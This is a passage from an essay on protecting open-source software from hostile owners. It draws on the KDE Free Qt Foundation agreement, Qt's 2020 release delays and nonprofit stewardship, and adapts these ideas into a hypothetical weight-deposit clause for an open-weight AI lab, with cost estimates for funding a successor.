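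- The whole board, including the company's own members, votes to go ahead.

The foundation must then give at least three months' notice, and it can't act if the company fixes the problem in that time. An owner that stopped releasing could therefore go 15 months before the foundation could act.

The threat that the foundation could publish Qt under BSD terms works because Qt's owner, like MySQL's, earns money from companies that pay to use the software in closed products without copyleft obligations. If Qt were available under BSD terms, those companies would have little reason to pay.

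The contract also covers some obvious ways to evade it. If the company moves a feature out of Qt into a separate package, the feature stays under the agreement. The owner may not transfer the copyrights in a way that would defeat the agreement unless the buyer signs it first. The foundation can ask a court in Oslo to order the company to comply.

However, the company has no duty to maintain or improve the free edition. The foundation's licence does not cover code that the company keeps private, and it is less clear whether the licence covers a version that the company has sold to customers but never published.

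### Two sales and a spin-off

The agreement had provided for a buyout or merger since at least 2004 (KDE, 2004). After taking over Trolltech, Nokia signed its own version in July 2009. Nokia had also added the LGPL as a licence for Qt, which made it easier to use Qt for free in closed-source programs.

By 2012 Nokia was withdrawing from Qt. That July, KDE (2012) announced that Nokia's obligations would pass to whoever bought Qt. Digia, a Finnish software company, bought it in September, signed a letter accepting the existing terms and agreed a new contract the following April. Digia later moved Qt into The Qt Company, now called Qt Group, which also accepted the terms. The 2015 agreement extended the protection, which had covered desktop Linux and Android, to Windows, macOS and Apple's phones (Schmidt-Wischhöfer, 2016).

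The contract therefore survived every change of owner, and its protection grew. But these owners also had commercial reasons to keep Qt free. In *New agreement with the KDE Free Qt Foundation*, Knoll (2016) credits the open-source edition with bringing in users, feedback and contributions. No owner seriously tested the contract, so it is hard to say how Qt would have fared without it.

### The owner that used the full twelve months

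The safeguard was tested in 2020, though not by a sale. In January, The Qt Company announced that only paying customers would get long-term support releases, which bring fixes to an older version for several years. In April, it told KDE that the pandemic had increased pressure on its short-term income and that it was considering withholding every release from free users for a year. Schmidt-Wischhöfer, one of KDE's representatives on the foundation's board, made this public in *Qt, Open Source and corona* (2020).

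The company replied that online discussions about Qt's future did "not reflect the views or plans of The Qt Company", according to *Open Source Advocates Hope They Don't Have to Fork Qt* (2020). It never imposed the general delay on open-source releases, but it did withhold the long-term releases. It released version 5.15.3 as open source one day short of a year after paying customers received it, as Phoronix's *Commercial-Only Qt 5.15.3 LTS Now Released As Open-Source* reports. Phoronix's *Qt 5.15.6 LTS Open-Source Version Released* describes the same interval for version 5.15.6.

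The contract worked as written, but free users still got fixes a year late. The delay matters most for security. In *Qt and Open Source*, the maintainer of a web browser built on Qt called a year's delay in security updates unacceptable. KDE's negotiators had been trying to remove the twelve-month delay from the contract before the dispute began.

KDE filled part of the gap itself with a public set of fixes for the older version, which Pol (2021) announced that April in *Announcing KDE's Qt 5 Patch Collection*. KDE kept it going for five years, and in May 2026 Astals Cid (2026) reported in *The KDE Patchset Collection has been rebased on top of Qt 5.15.19* that it now included the last Qt 5 release.

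The foundation has never had to publish Qt itself. According to KDE (2025), its relations with Qt Group were good by 2025, KDE was starting to consider another update to the contract, and the foundation had just regained access to its bank account. A safeguard like this needs people to maintain it for decades, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

### Would a nonprofit owner have saved Sun's projects?

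The Qt contract leaves the software with a company. Four days after Oracle announced that it would buy Sun, the free-software advocate Bradley Kühn argued for going further in *Fork Well* (Kühn, 2009). He blamed the danger to MySQL and the other projects on the lack of a nonprofit to look after them. One company owned the copyrights and trademarks and employed nearly all the main developers, so a change in that company could disrupt all of the projects.

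A nonprofit that owns a project can refuse to sell it, and its purpose stays the same when its sponsors change. Broadcom could therefore restrict Bitnami's catalogue but not Helm, which belongs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation. The nonprofit has to receive the project's name as well, though, and Oracle kept the Java EE name when it gave the project to the Eclipse Foundation.

The usual objection to foundations is that they do not pay for development. OpenOffice stagnated after Apache took it over. Knoll says Qt's commercial business funds most of the work on Qt. Widenius also thought people mattered more than ownership. In Moody's *Who Owns Commercial Open Source*, he calls the scattering of MySQL's developers a bigger threat than Oracle itself and offers to hire them or find them a good home.

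Kühn had already partly answered this objection with a second condition, that not too many of the main developers should share an employer. OpenOffice had a neutral owner but few remaining developers. PyTorch came closer to meeting both conditions under the Linux Foundation, but Meta then contributed much less. A foundation can stop a buyer from taking over a project, but the project still needs someone to employ its programmers. Kühn also admitted that projects started inside a company rarely make the change successfully.

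### Copyright in many hands

Developers can also protect a project by never putting all its copyrights under one owner. Eben Moglen, a lawyer who led the Software Freedom Law Center, argued this in an opinion on the Sun purchase, which Corbet quotes. If several parties owned significant parts of MySQL, none of them could sell a closed version alone. The Linux kernel is the best-known example. Thousands of people and companies own parts of it, too many for any buyer to negotiate with.

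Spreading ownership among many contributors protects a project only if its licence is copyleft. PostgreSQL has many contributors and no single owner, but its licence is permissive. The Commission's decision describes how EnterpriseDB built closed commercial products on it. Redis also had a permissive licence, so the company could relicense the core without asking its outside contributors.

Nobody can buy PostgreSQL because its copyright is spread among many contributors, so the open version continues regardless of what EnterpriseDB sells. Spreading the copyright would do little to protect most open-weight models, which have no outside contributors.

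### A Qt-style clause for a model

Suppose Marram, the hypothetical lab, wants to reassure its users before anyone offers to buy it. It could sign a contract like Qt's with an independent nonprofit, but it would have to change several terms.

The 15-month Qt timetable is too slow for AI models, because at the doubling times Mozilla reports, new models can handle tasks 7 to 14 times as long by the end of it. The contract could instead let the nonprofit act, with one month's notice, if the owner sold access to a model for six months without publishing its weights. After those seven months, new models would handle tasks 2.4 to 3.5 times as long.

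A separate trigger would have to cover an owner that stopped building models altogether, say after twelve months without an important open release. The owner could try to restart the twelve months by releasing a tiny model that nobody wanted. Qt's contract deals with this by requiring releases that meet normal industry practice for a toolkit. No comparable standard exists for models, so Marram and the nonprofit would have to agree on tests in advance, and the questions would have to stay private so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

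The penalty has to change too, because publishing Qt under the BSD licence would give away something its owner sells, whereas Marram already gives Marram-1 away under Apache. The nonprofit would need the right to publish things that Marram keeps secret. It would also need to have copies of them beforehand, because a buyer in a dispute with the nonprofit would have good reason to hand over incomplete files. KDE doesn't have this problem because it can get Qt's code from the internet.

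Marram would therefore deposit the following for each model as soon as it finished training:

- the weights, with several earlier checkpoints and their optimizer states
- the code that prepared the data and ran the training
- the data recipe, and the data itself where Marram may lawfully share it

Storing Marram-1's 15 trillion tokens of text would be cheap, because at about four bytes per token they would take up 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Rights in the data are a bigger obstacle, because Marram may have licensed some of it only for its own use.

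The nonprofit would also have to check that the deposit worked. It could start from the checkpoint saved 99% of the way through training, run the last 1% and compare the result with Marram's finished weights. Small differences would be normal, since the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines. At the rates used earlier, the check would cost about $15,000 in chip time.

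If a buyer licensed Marram's technology and hired its staff, the contract would still bind Marram, and its deadline would still pass if the remaining employees could not release anything. But the contract would not cover models that the buyer made with Marram's pipeline. Marram could require anyone who licensed the pipeline to accept the same terms, though that would probably lower the price substantially. Nvidia would hardly have paid Poolside $6 billion for a pipeline that a nonprofit might soon publish. Marram's investors would have good reason to oppose the clause, so the best time to sign it is early, when the lab needs users' trust more than it needs a buyer.

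The clause could also force the release of a model that the owner had withheld because it was dangerous. The nonprofit could have the power to delay publication of such a model. But an owner could then call every model dangerous, so someone independent of both sides would have to judge the danger.

### Who pays for the next training run?

Even a perfect deposit contains only work that somebody has already done.

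| Model when the nonprofit may act | What it could publish | What outsiders would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Marram-1, already public | The recipe, code and checkpoints | Money and staff to update it |
| Marram-2, finished but withheld | The weights and everything behind them | Money and staff to update it |
| Marram-2, half trained | The latest checkpoint, but only if the contract requires deposits during training | About $750,000 of chip time, if it is the same size as Marram-1, and people who can finish the run |
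| Marram-3, not yet started | Nothing except Marram's older methods | Almost everything |

To build Marram-3, the nonprofit would have to become a lab. Suppose it employed 20 researchers at $300,000 each and paid for three full training runs a year, since some would fail. That would cost $6 million a year for staff and $4.5 million for chips. At a 4% annual payout, the nonprofit would need an endowment of about $263 million, for a model of only 8 billion parameters. By comparison, the federal government and Nvidia awarded $152 million to the project that Ai2 leads.

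The buyer could instead deposit a sum with the nonprofit and get it back when it published the next model. If the buyer stopped releasing models, a $10.5 million deposit could pay for about a year of the nonprofit's work. The risk of losing that money might influence a small buyer, but a company like Nvidia could treat it as a modest fee for closing the model.

Qt has the same problem. If the foundation published the toolkit under BSD terms, Qt would lose much of the income that pays for its development. KDE could continue that development, but it would have to find other companies to pay the programmers. The clause is most useful as a deterrent, and it deters only an owner that would lose something from publication.

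### Has anyone in AI tried this?

Software suppliers often deposit source code with a third party in case they go out of business, and AI labs could make similar arrangements in private contracts. Some public commitments offer part of this protection. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That protects the weights from deletion, but Anthropic holds the copies itself and gives no outsider the right to publish them. Ai2's complete Olmo releases go further than a deposit because they are already public, so nobody has to wait for the supplier to go out of business.

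Regulators can also impose binding terms. When the European Commission approved Broadcom's purchase of VMware in July 2023, it required Broadcom to give its competitor Marvell, and any later entrant, the source code of certain storage drivers under an irrevocable open-source licence. The commitments were set for ten years, with a trustee to monitor them. Oracle's pledges included none of these terms. But the Commission wrote the terms to address a specific threat it had found to Marvell, so they did nothing for Bitnami's users.

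The US Justice Department could also seek binding terms for Hugging Face, but Stan mentions none in an account of its inquiry in late October. Nvidia has so far offered a public pledge that no outside body enforces. That is closer to what Oracle did in 2009 than to the Qt contract.
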